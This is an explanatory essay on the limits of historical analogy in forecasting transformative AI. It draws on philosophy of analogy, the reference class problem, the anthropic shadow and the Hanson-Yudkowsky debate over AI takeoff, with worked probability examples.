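# When historical analogy fails: new mechanisms, past technologies and transformative AI

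## What is the argument against relying on historical analogy?

People often predict what artificial intelligence will do to work, wealth or politics by comparing it with electricity, the steam engine, the printing press or the atomic bomb, and expecting it to run a similar course. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a November commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) reassured readers that technology has made lives better before and that history is "a helpful guide" when the times feel unprecedented. Critics object that AI may work in a way that no earlier technology did, and that a comparison with earlier technologies could not reveal this.

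The argument is that electricity, television, the internet and the telephone had no means of automating all mental work, so their failure to do so does not show that AI will fail too. A reader made roughly this argument in the comments under *But AI is Different*, a blog post attacking the habit of exempting AI from historical comparison. The reader wrote that AI has a much clearer mechanism for taking over mental tasks than any of those inventions had, so their record is not persuasive on that question. The same reader was content to use the record of past technologies to predict how AI will spread through the economy.

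### The basic terms

The opening remark in that exchange is a historical analogy, an inference that a new case will turn out like an earlier one because the two are alike in some respects. Parents reason this way when they expect a second child to walk at the age the first one did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the general form: S resembles T in certain known respects; S has some further feature Q; therefore T also has Q, or something like it. Here S is electricity or television, T is AI, and Q is that people still do most of the mental work.

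The argument depends on the idea of a mechanism, which is the set of interacting parts and the causal process by which they produce an outcome. The mechanism that refills a toilet cistern, for example, consists of a float, a valve and water. The float opens the valve as the water level falls and closes it as the level rises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) stresses that a mechanism is always the mechanism of some particular phenomenon. In this argument, a new mechanism is one that was absent from every case in the historical comparison.

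The remaining vocabulary comes from research on forecasting. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrates nearly all of it with a story in *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how long the draft would take to finish. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. The members had thought about their outline, the chapters already written and their pace so far. Forecasting this way, by modelling how the new case itself works, is called taking the inside view.

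Kahneman then asked a colleague, an expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Those teams were the reference class, the set of past cases to which a forecaster assigns the new one. About 40 percent had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The 40 percent is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in the reference class. A forecaster who predicts from such results, without modelling the new case in detail, is taking the outside view. Kahneman's team took eight more years to finish the book, which the ministry never used.

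Kahneman calls the accuracy of that forecast a fluke. He defends the outside view on general grounds, saying it will show roughly where the answer lies "if the reference class is properly chosen". His story also suggests why the class was a good one. Divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies delayed his team. Nobody could have foreseen those particular events, but similar ones had presumably delayed the other teams too, so the record of those teams already reflected such delays.

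Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, defined transformative AI as AI that would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complains that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. Open Philanthropy suspected that loose talk of a "4th industrial revolution" was partly to blame. An assistant that saves an office an hour a day would fall far short of the definition, which requires a change as large as the one that moved most families off the land and into wage work.

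People can expect AI to resemble past technologies and still expect a great deal of it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as "normal". They argue against viewing AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

### The argument in premises

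The argument against relying on such comparisons has four premises.

1. Certain mechanisms, working under certain conditions, produced the pattern found in the past cases.
2. A comparison with those cases carries information only about what those mechanisms did.
3. A technology with a new mechanism can depart from the pattern.
4. Nothing in the comparison shows whether the technology has such a mechanism.

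Someone who relies only on the historical comparison will therefore make the same forecast whether or not a new mechanism is present.

A household budget shows the same structure. Suppose a family has ten years of electricity bills, none above $150 a month. From the bills alone, the sensible forecast for next year is under $150 a month. Then in January the family buys an electric car and starts charging it at home. The forecast can now fail even though the bills were accurate, because no study of them would have revealed the car. The car doesn't affect the water bill, however. Similarly, whether AI contains a new mechanism depends on which outcome someone is forecasting.

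A little probability makes the gap in the reasoning exact. Write B for a break with the past pattern and M for the presence of a new mechanism for the outcome in question. Then

P(B) = P(M) × P(B | M) + P(not M) × P(B | not M).

None of the past cases contained the new mechanism, so they bear most directly on the last factor, P(B | not M). Suppose the pattern broke in 2 percent of them. A forecaster who answers "2 percent" has assumed either that no new mechanism is present or that one would make no difference. If there were a 30 percent chance of a new mechanism, and a 50 percent chance of a break given that mechanism, the total would be about 16 percent, with 15 points coming from the possible new mechanism and 1.4 from the base rate. These figures are invented, but nearly all of the answer comes from judgments about the technology, which forecasters have to make by examining it.

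In *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) quotes a person who reasoned that, since nobody has ever seen an "AGI takeoff", any attempt to understand one must use the outside view. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks; a takeoff is its rapid improvement beyond human ability.) Kokotajlo thought this exactly backwards, because the outside view would work well if there were many past takeoffs to draw on, and there have been none.

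The argument's weak point is that almost every technology contains some new mechanism. A steam engine has parts and processes that a water wheel lacks, and an electric motor differs from both, yet some patterns, such as most adults working for a living, survived all of these changes. If a pattern has survived several new mechanisms, we have reason to think it doesn't depend much on the mechanism, and so to set P(B | M) low. Past cases therefore provide some information about new mechanisms in general, and the premise that they inform us only about old ones is a little too strong. But they cannot provide information about this particular mechanism, which might be the one the pattern depends on. How much a pattern's survival should raise our confidence in it is a question for the theory of analogy.

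*But AI is Different* makes a stronger objection, aimed at people who can answer any comparison by imagining a future system powerful enough to defeat it. When told that societies have controlled coerced populations for millennia, they can reply that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. If the point is that progress depends on building physical computing capacity, they can say that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around the constraint. The post calls the premise of such a system "self-sealing" because no observation of present systems could count against it.

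That complaint is fair when someone merely asserts that AI is different. It is much weaker when someone names the parts of the supposed mechanism and says how those parts interact and what they would produce, because other people can then check the claims. The person who replied about electricity and television therefore needs to explain how AI would do all mental work. In a signed comment under the post, an autonomous AI agent called Luci countered that assigning an unprecedented system to a reference class takes as much unsupported judgment as exempting it from one. Luci concluded that we should be very uncertain, and that such uncertainty favours caution when the stakes are lopsided. The step to caution needs premises about the stakes, which the argument from mechanisms does not include.

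### Three claims under one name

Objections to historical analogy often combine three claims that need quite different support.

The weak claim is that analogy cannot prove continuity. Establishing this doesn't require a survey of past forecasts, because an analogy supports its conclusion without guaranteeing it. A single case, such as the electric car, shows how true premises can lead to a false forecast. The weak claim refutes anyone who offers "electricity did not do it" as proof of continuity. It is a weak objection to careful forecasters, who don't claim to have proof, and it applies equally to every forecast from experience, including good ones.

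The strong claim is that historical analogy predictably leads people to expect too little change. The historian Adam Tooze makes a similar claim in *Against historic normalization* (2026). He argues that the analogies people use mostly console them, so they underestimate both the danger and the novelty of their situation. One version of the strong claim is true by construction. If the historical record contains no break and the forecaster predicts none, the forecaster can only err by missing one. We can infer the direction of the errors from this, but not how common they are or whether another method would have made fewer.

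People can choose from more than one historical precedent, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, pointed out in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. If one AI project suddenly races ahead of the world, people can say afterwards that this resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy accelerates, as the economist Robin Hanson expected, they can say that it resembled the invention of agriculture. If nothing happens, they can say that the excitement resembled the apocalyptic prophecies of Daniel. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis" and preferred to reason about causes.

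His point counts against the strong claim as well as against analogy, because a method that can supply a precedent for any outcome has no built-in direction. Alarming precedents are easy to find. An essay from the R Street Institute, a policy research group, on whether AI will be a break or a continuation includes a comparison with the Black Death, which killed 30 to 50 percent of England's population and wrecked serfdom there. The essay doesn't settle the question. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* discusses the Luddites and the hard decades for workers before the 1840s. The strong claim must therefore be an empirical claim about which precedents people usually choose.

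Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) report in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers have a strong tendency to treat their problems as unique and to neglect the statistics of the past. This suggests that people use precedent too little. But the finding applies only partly to AI. It concerns people judging their own plans and choices, where past cases usually contain the relevant causes, and whether past cases contain the causes relevant to AI is in dispute.

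To establish the strong claim, a researcher would need a list of forecasts based on precedent, chosen without regard to how they turned out, with a record of whether each one overestimated or underestimated change. A collection of famous misses would not suffice, because they are famous for being wrong. The list would have to include unremarkable successes and cases where someone announced a break with the past but the old pattern held. The researcher would also need forecasts on the same questions from people who reasoned about mechanisms, because without that comparison a run of errors might show only that forecasting is hard.

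The third claim is that historians, and commentators who think historically, are especially prone to the error. Even a well-supported strong claim would not establish this, because economists, engineers and investors also argue from precedent. A study would have to compare historians with these other groups on the same questions, at the same time and with the same information. It would also have to separate professional historians from columnists who cite history.

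Fisher and Severini (2025) find in *Making AI Inevitable* that the disciplines best placed to study long-run technological change have often dismissed questions about it, particularly those from the technology industry. Neglecting a question is different from answering it wrongly, though the two might share some causes. Individual cases are mixed. Tooze, who warns against comforting analogies, is a historian, and so was Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that the pace of technological progress would go to infinity by 2025.

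### What the argument leaves open

None of the four premises mentions AI, so a person could accept them all, examine the technology and conclude that AI is another technology like electricity. Whether AI contains a new mechanism is a separate question with its own evidence. One candidate comes from a reader of Transformer, who argued that earlier inventions extended the reach of human thinking, whereas AI substitutes for it.

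Fisher and Severini place a heavy burden on those who expect transformation, who must argue that intelligence without biology is feasible and recognisable, that the historical process stays much the same over the long term, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. The last two claims are appeals to past patterns. Forecasters who expect a break with the past because computing power has always grown also rely on precedent, so the argument from mechanisms applies to them too. Whatever drove the growth could stop, and the curve would not show it in advance.

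The argument also does not imply that a departure from the past would be for the worse. Fisher and Severini place the question of whether AI will transform society before the question of whether the change would help or harm, and they complain that public debate skips to the second. Schlott's headline combines the two, because it contains both the claim that AI will follow the past pattern and the claim that the pattern is a good one. Doubting the first claim is not in itself a reason to fear AI. For example, the family with the electric car pays more for electricity than ten years of bills would have suggested, but it no longer buys petrol.

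## When does a past pattern carry over to a new case?

A forecaster can't judge an analogy just by counting likenesses, because two cases can be alike in ways that have no bearing on the pattern in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Having the same colour as another swan follows the same logical rules as having the same length as another line segment. In both cases, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that line segments of equal length do too, because the likeness, though real, has nothing to do with flocking.

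### Likenesses between cases and causes within them

In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed drawing an analogy as a table with two columns, one for the familiar case and one for the new case. Each row shows a similarity or difference between the cases, which Hesse called a horizontal relation. Vertical relations connect the features of a single case, usually as cause and effect. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis, and in several cases have moons. Those similarities are all horizontal relations. The strength of his argument depends on a vertical relation, namely whether turning on an axis or having a moon helps sustain life.

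Hesse set three requirements for a good analogical argument. The cases must share observable properties. The relations between properties within each case must be causal, with no compelling reason to deny that causes of the same kind operate in the new case. And the known differences must not include any property or causal relation essential to the familiar case. Physicists once modelled heat as a fluid, and the comparison helped them develop the theory of heat conduction. But a fluid's total amount stays constant as it flows, and experiments showed that heat can turn into work, so heat lacked an essential property of a fluid.

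Suppose someone argues that the printing press made text cheap and gave authors more work, so language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it), which also make text cheap, should give authors more work too. In Hesse's scheme, the argument has the following form.

| | Printing press | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Alike | Lowers the cost of producing a page | Lowers the cost of producing a page |
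| Alike | Does work that copyists did by hand | Does work that writers did by hand |
| Different | Multiplies a text that a person has written | Composes a new text on request |
| Different | Gives every reader the same text | Can give each reader a different text |
| Causal relation the conclusion needs | Cheap copies bring more buyers; printers then want more new texts, which only people can write | Cheap text may bring more readers, but people are no longer the only source of new texts |
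| Conclusion | More work for authors | Does not follow from the comparison |

Printing made more work for authors because presses could copy texts but not compose them, whereas AI can compose them. The history of printing therefore gives no reason to expect authors to benefit from AI without a further premise, such as that readers will insist on human writers or that publishers will need people to direct and check the machines. Either could be true, so authors won't necessarily lose out.

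The printing press is a more useful precedent for the claim that cheap text will be produced faster than people can check it for accuracy. That claim depends on the cost of producing text falling while the cost of checking it stays the same, and whether the machine copies or composes makes little difference to that. But a language model might also make checking cheaper, which a press could not do, and a careful forecaster would include that difference in the comparison.

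An analogy between two technologies can therefore support one forecast but not another. Hesse's account doesn't quite allow for this, because she judged which properties were essential without regard to the conclusion being drawn. The encyclopedia makes this criticism and adds that her other two requirements are too strict. Physicists reason well from water flowing in a pipe to current flowing in a wire because the equations match, regardless of whether the two look alike. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Gentner (2025) likewise defines analogy in general as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are similar.

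Nor is causal knowledge always necessary. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. He knew that metal points attracted the fluid and guessed that they would attract lightning too, though he knew of no causal link between this attraction and the twelve shared properties. He then proposed a test, writing, "Let the experiment be made." A forecaster who compares AI with electricity can rarely run such a test, because a society goes through such a change only once.

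### A general test or local facts?

Paul Bartha's 2010 account starts with causes and uses them to determine which similarities matter. He sets two conditions. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the familiar case between the known similarities and the further feature someone wants to carry over. The second, potential for generalization, requires some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, and no critical difference that would prevent it.

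For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter. By analogy, the cube should have the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Bartha would test this analogy by checking whether each assumption in the proof for rectangles has a counterpart in three dimensions. Counting the many differences between boxes and rectangles would be pointless. A forecaster who relies on history has to check causes in the same way. "New machines have always left people with work" describes a pattern, but it contains no prior association until someone explains why the machines left people with work.

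The connection also determines whether a difference weakens an analogy. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that Mars might have simple life. Antarctica is more like Mars today than Mars 3.5 billion years ago, when the planet was probably warmer. But cold makes it harder for life to survive, so the Antarctic discovery supports life on ancient Mars more strongly, even though ancient Mars is less similar. Likewise, pointing out that AI differs from electricity doesn't show whether the difference weakens or strengthens the analogy.

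John Norton doubts that anyone can complete a general test for telling good analogies from bad ones. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that each scheme lets through some bad analogies, and that when philosophers add conditions to fix this, the improved scheme still leaves the crucial weighing to intuition. He argues instead that particular facts about the subject matter justify an inference, and that these facts differ from case to case.

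Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon is one of Norton's main examples. Through a telescope, Galileo saw points of light appear in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and then grow until they joined it. Mountain peaks on Earth catch the sun in the same way at dawn. He inferred that the moon had mountains and used the geometry of triangles to calculate that the highest was about four miles tall. Norton thinks this inference depended little on the moon's resemblance to Earth. It was justified because straight rays of sunlight cast the moon's shadows, and Galileo could equally have thought of a face turning towards a lantern, with the tip of the nose lit first. The resemblance to Earth was misleading elsewhere, since other dark patches on the moon looked like seas but hold no water. Even the sound inference was risky, because Galileo had to assume that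 no other mechanism could make points of light behave as they did.

Engineers treat analogies as Norton recommends. According to the Reynolds analogy, a fluid moving through a pipe loses heat to the walls by the same process through which friction slows it. This gives the equation f/8 = St, where f measures the friction and St the rate of heat transfer. Friction is easy to measure and heat transfer is hard, so the equation would save a lot of work if it were true. Engineers tested it to find out where it holds, which no rule for weighing similarities against differences would have shown. It holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow, but fails for liquids in turbulent flow and for any fluid in smooth flow.

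Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal formula but replies that Norton's theory fits only a restricted class of analogies. The encyclopedia raises a similar concern. Norton's advice is useful when the shared fact is plain, as with shadows, but much less useful when people disagree about whether there is one, as they usually do with AI. Norton's original paper on the theory recommends controlling the risk by learning more facts, which is sound advice but doesn't settle what to believe in the meantime.

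The two philosophers would still ask much the same thing of someone who cites the steam engine, namely what made the pattern hold then and whether that factor is still present. They differ more over what follows when nobody knows. Bartha's conditions can be used to show that a conclusion is plausible in the sense of deserving investigation, which is weaker than being probable. Many people who argue from precedent show that continuity is a serious possibility and then treat it as the likely result.

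### The extrapolator's circle

Asking whether the old cause is still at work leads to a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), calls the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi (2019) summarizes it in *Extrapolation of causal effects*. Suppose X causes Y by way of Z in a familiar case, and someone wants to know whether X causes Y in a new one. To be sure that the cases are similar, they need to check that X causes Z and Z causes Y in the new case. But those two checks already answer the question, so the familiar case has contributed nothing.

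One way to avoid the circle is to assume that a finding carries over unless someone knows of a relevant difference between the cases, which Steel calls simple induction. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott points out that this rule lets people extrapolate most freely when they know least about the cases, because they will then know of few differences. Anyone who says that AI will follow the pattern of past technologies until someone shows otherwise is relying on this rule.

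Steel's own solution is to compare only the stages where the two mechanisms are likely to differ. He calls this comparative process tracing, and his main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould. Aflatoxin causes cancer in rats, but experiments found no such effect in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer than others, but many of them also carried hepatitis B, which causes the same disease, and nobody could ethically feed people aflatoxin to find out. To learn whether humans were more like rats or mice, researchers compared how the three species break the poison down. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively while rats and humans did not. So the rat was the better guide, and the researchers reached that conclusion without tracing the whole path to cancer in humans.

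The method saves further effort when every path to the outcome passes through one late stage. If changing the cause still affects that stage in the new case, earlier differences haven't blocked the effect, and researchers don't need to examine them one by one.

Khosrowi's objection suggests that this often will not work for a technology that people are still developing. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and already had cancer, and the question was whether the poison had caused it. A forecast concerns a cause that has not yet operated and an effect that nobody has yet seen. Khosrowi gives the example of a programme that hands out bed nets to prevent malaria. The nets help only if people install them properly, and some people might use them for fishing instead. Where nobody has ever received a net, researchers cannot learn from existing statistics what people would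 do with one. They could hand out nets to find out, but then the evidence from the earlier programme would again be redundant.

Khosrowi thinks other kinds of evidence can help. Researchers could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask residents how they would use a net. They can run a similar test and survey in the example of authors and language models, where the late stage in the chain is a publisher's decision to pay a person for a new text. For the test, they can give an existing model a commission and see whether editors accept the result. For the survey, they can ask publishers whom they would hire if the machine's work were good enough. The answers would be useful, although publishers may misjudge their own future behaviour or have reasons to misreport it.

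AI raises two difficulties that the toxicologists did not face. First, the human liver did not change while they studied it, but developers keep replacing AI models, so a match found this year may not hold for the next version. Second, the technology can change the arrangements around it. Steel cites the anthropologist James Scott's account of a Malaysian village where a government irrigation project made two rice crops a year possible. Rich and poor villagers both gained at first. Then landowners found that the short time between crops made it better to rent combine harvesters than to hire labourers. Poorer villagers lost wages, and the wealthy had less reason to provide the feasts and bonuses they had used to secure willing workers. Someone with an accurate account of the village before the project could easily have failed to foresee these changes. The Lucas critique in economics is the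 related point that a relationship estimated under one policy may fail under another.

Steel's method is therefore better at ruling out an analogy with an unfinished technology than at confirming one. A mismatch at a stage the outcome has to pass through shows that the precedent doesn't support predicting that outcome, while a match shows only that the precedent applies to the technology as it is now. Confidence can grow as the technology spreads and people observe more of the stages, but by then there is less left to forecast.

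Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, praises Steel's method as the best analysis so far but concludes that some extrapolation may be possible without it. Base rates seem the most likely example, since a forecaster can count outcomes in past cases without studying their causes.

### One event in many classes

Estimating a probability from past cases requires deciding which cases to count. A fifty-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons belongs with other fifty-year-olds, with smokers and with marathon runners, and each group has a different death rate. The reference class problem is that an event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the event alone doesn't determine which class to use.

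A forecast about AI can depend heavily on the choice of reference class, even when no technology in any candidate class has broken the pattern in question. Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that AI will break a pattern that no earlier technology broke. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of a first break after n cases without one is 1/(n + 2). If the class is general-purpose technologies, such as steam and electricity, and the forecaster counts five of them, the probability is 1/7, or about 14 percent. If the class is important inventions and the forecaster counts 200, it is about 0.5 percent. AI belongs to both classes, so the choice between them changes the estimate by a factor of almost thirty without any new evidence about AI.

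Narrowing the class doesn't solve the problem. Each added requirement makes the remaining cases more like AI but leaves fewer of them, and a class whose members share everything relevant about AI might contain only AI.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects more than frequentism, the theory that identifies probabilities with frequencies and the one philosophers often associate with the problem. He claims that the other main theories of probability either face a version of it or avoid it only because they are too uninformative to guide anyone's expectations. His remedy is to treat conditional probability as basic. On this view, the marathon runner has one probability of dying given that he is a smoker and another given that he is a runner, but no single probability of dying apart from any such condition. Hájek concedes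 that a person who has to act must still decide which condition to rely on.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that purely statistical tools can keep the reference class problem small across a large set of predictions, but can't solve it for an individual case. Someone forecasting what AI will do to civilisation faces an individual case, unlike an insurer with a million customers.

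People defend a reference class by explaining why its members should behave alike. The curriculum teams were a good class for Kahneman's textbook because similar delays had presumably affected them all. That is a claim about causes, so even forecasters who use base rates to avoid discussing mechanisms have to discuss them when they defend their reference class.

### What the record leaves out

What we can learn from a reference class also depends on how its cases were selected. People compare AI with printing, steam and electricity, which everyone remembers because they spread. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) describes a man who seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has ever had a fatal heart attack. He has learned almost nothing about the diet. If he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100, he would have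 learned a lot.

Extinction is the extreme case. No society's own history includes its extinction, although its neighbours' histories might, and humanity as a whole has no neighbours to keep the record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes the past look safer than it was. Their model has a catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano, that occurs in a given period with probability P. Humanity survives it with probability Q. For people who exist afterwards, the probability that the catastrophe occurred is

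PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this comes to 1/11, or about 9 percent, so the true probability is 5.5 times what survivors would infer. The gap widens as the catastrophe becomes deadlier, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should place no confidence in estimates based on history for events that nobody could survive. They suggest that the lack of very large recent impact craters may show this effect. Such impacts could be a real danger and still be missing from the record, because a recent one would have left nobody to find the crater.

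Thomas accepts the formula but not the conclusion drawn from it. If the true rate is 1/2, survivors should expect to find eruptions in only about one period in eleven. It doesn't follow that survivors who find this frequency should put the rate at 1/2, because at that rate there would hardly ever be survivors. Long survival is itself evidence that the rate is low, and Thomas argues that this evidence cancels out survivors' tendency to see too few eruptions.

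Suppose there has been one eruption in eleven periods, and compare a true rate of 1/2 per period with a true rate of 1/11, keeping Q at 0.1. Among worlds that survive all eleven periods, exactly one eruption is about four times as common at the high rate as at the low rate, which is the effect behind the anthropic shadow. But only about one world in 700 survives at the high rate, compared with 39 in 100 at the low rate, and this favours the low rate by about 280 to 1. Combining the two effects favours the low rate by about 72 to 1. Getting one head in eleven coin tosses favours a heads probability of 1/11 over 1/2 by the same ratio.

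The match with the coin is exact for a simple reason. The probability of seeing k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal, is

C(n, k) × P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to arrange k eruptions among n periods. The deadliness of the eruptions appears only in the last factor, which has the same value whatever P is. It drops out when anyone compares one possible rate with another.

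A defender of the anthropic shadow can answer that we could only have observed survival, and that we can't learn anything from an observation we were bound to make. Similarly, someone whose fishing net has six-inch holes learns nothing about small fish by failing to catch any. Thomas replies that what we can learn depends on why the net has big holes. If its maker designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though the net could not have caught one. He also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history but whose existence never depended on it. The Martian should treat Earth's long survival as evidence of a low rate of catastrophe, and a human with the same information has no good reason to disagree. Thomas has the stronger argument about the model itself, though he admits that one step is controversial, namely how to reason about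 chance events that affect how many observers there will be.

A clean record can therefore be good evidence of safety from hazards that were present throughout it. Thomas adopts a calculation by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall and defends it against their own doubts. In this calculation, humanity's survival for about 200,000 years favours a natural extinction risk of one in 100 million a year over a risk of seven in 100,000 by about a million to one. The evidence is so strong because natural hazards had all that time to cause extinction, whereas a newly created hazard has had almost none. If a new technology carried a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, humanity would have a 95 percent chance of surviving the first five years and a 45 percent chance of surviving the first eighty. Five clean years would barely distinguish that technology from a harmless one, and the 200,000 years before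 its invention would provide no evidence about its risk.

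## Is it better to extend a trend or to model its causes?

When a trend has held for a long time, a forecaster can extend it, or can work out what causes it and ask whether those causes will last. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky debated which approach to take, on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. Yudkowsky's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for one AI improving itself, within weeks or even hours, until it far surpasses everything else. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to speed up growth enormously, but across the whole economy rather than inside one project.

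### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson set out his forecast in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). He divided the human past into long eras of steady growth, which he called growth modes, separated by short transitions. For the foraging era he measured population growth, from about 10,000 protohumans to 4 million modern humans over 2 million years. For the later eras he relied mainly on estimates of world output.

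| Era | Time to double | Speed-up over the era before | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60-fold | 10 by 2008 |

More tentatively, Hanson added an earlier mode in which animal brains grew, from the first animals to the first protohumans. Each transition took much less time than the old mode had needed for a single doubling. If the next transition resembles the last two, he reasoned, growth will speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, and the world economy will double every week to month.

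Dividing 15 years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives three weeks, so Hanson's range must involve another step. *Phase Shifts*, a commentary on his work, describes one. Hanson expected the industrial era to speed up further before it ended, until output doubled about every six years. If growth then sped up 150- to 300-fold, output would double every one to two weeks.

The predicted dates are less certain than the predicted growth rates. If every era lasts for a similar number of doublings, the next transition is already overdue. If the industrial era lasts for 16 doublings, as the era of brain growth did, the transition should come by about 2075. Ten years earlier, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) had used a model of the supply and demand for investment capital and put fast growth about a century and a half away. He later restated the forecast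 as a test in *Testing My Growth Model*, predicting that within a century or so the economy should take less than five years to switch to doubling every month or faster. He admitted there that the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras are poor.

Hanson also considered causes. He argued that no improvement in a single sector could speed up the whole economy so much, because each sector is only a small part of it. The exception is human labour, since about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. He therefore guessed that the next transition would come from machines that could do most mental work, probably emulations, which are computer models made from scans of particular people's brains. Factories could make such workers faster than families can raise and educate children, and the workers would cost less as computing got cheaper. Computers would also improve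 faster as the computer industry grew.

That last step is a feedback loop, and Hanson regarded such loops as familiar. His post of 12 November 2008, which opens the collected debate with Yudkowsky, discusses companies that make tools for improving other tools. He wrote that cycles in which tools help to improve one another contribute to growth. On this description, AI that helps to build better AI is a powerful instance of an old mechanism. Yudkowsky thought the mechanism was new, because no earlier inventor could use an invention to redesign the mind that had produced it.

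Hanson's main objection to Yudkowsky was that people can invent new mechanisms far too easily. In a post from the debate, he advised testing a new idea "nearby", on cases we know a lot about, before applying it to the distant future, where he wanted to rely on ideas that had already worked elsewhere. He also predicted that people would find reasons to treat the next transition as an exception, as investors had when they said the old rules did not apply to internet companies.

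### Repeated tasks and new processes

Yudkowsky answered with a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), in which Plato argues that life must follow death because waking follows sleep and sleep follows waking. His companion Phaecrinon objects that dying and falling asleep are different processes. Plato replies that research supports the outside view, and that every manager of a late software project also claims to be a special case. But Phaecrinon points out that the research concerned tasks such as writing textbooks and shopping for Christmas, which people repeat under similar conditions and which run late for similar reasons. Sleep and death have no such process in common. Death could equally be compared to a candle that burns out and never relights, which would support the opposite conclusion.

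Phaecrinon cites engineers as people who succeed with the inside view. Very few arrangements of metal and fuel would land on the moon, yet engineers identified one before anything had landed there. Plato convincingly replies that engineers have a long record of accurate calculation, so we trust their models for the same reason we trust any other reliable method. People who predict the effects of AI from its mechanisms have no comparable record. Plato ends by warning that two people who argue about causes may find it easier to agree but still agree on something foolish.

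Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives the more vivid case of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The team slowly withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod, and at each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Before the last step, Fermi announced that this time the count would keep climbing. It did, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

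Fermi knew that the neutron count would keep growing, whereas someone extending the earlier pattern would have expected another plateau. He had calculated how many new neutrons each neutron would produce on average. The count levels off if that number is below one and grows exponentially if it is above one, and in this reactor it was 1.0006. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands intelligence as well as Fermi understood uranium, so nobody can use a theory of AI to give warnings that precise. He hoped for a rougher answer, such as whether AI that improves itself will run out of improvements or keep accelerating.

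### The Lucas critique and Moore's law

Yudkowsky took his general argument from economics. The Phillips curve shows higher inflation going with lower unemployment, so it seemed that a central bank could put more people in work by accepting more inflation. But economists had observed the curve while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. To lower unemployment further, the Federal Reserve stopped trying. Employers and workers then came to expect continuing inflation and planned for it. The curve shifted, and in the 1970s the country had high inflation and high unemployment together.

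In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern observed under one policy may depend on behaviour that a new policy will change. To predict the new policy's effects, he said, economists should start from things the policy won't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and work out how people will respond. This argument, now known as the Lucas critique, gives forecasters reason to think a pattern may break, but they still need a good model to predict what will replace it.

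Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every 18 months to two years. He recalls meeting the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose chart extended the trend in computing power to the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why progress would keep the same pace once such minds existed. Kurzweil replied that Moore's law would continue because of superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought this had the causes backwards, since engineers produce the trend and faster engineers should speed it up.

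He had already made the point in *The Weak Inside View* (2008), where he also said that he wouldn't bet against someone who extended Moore's law from 2008 to 2015, a period when human engineers would still be doing the work. He objected to extending the trend past the point where something else replaced them.

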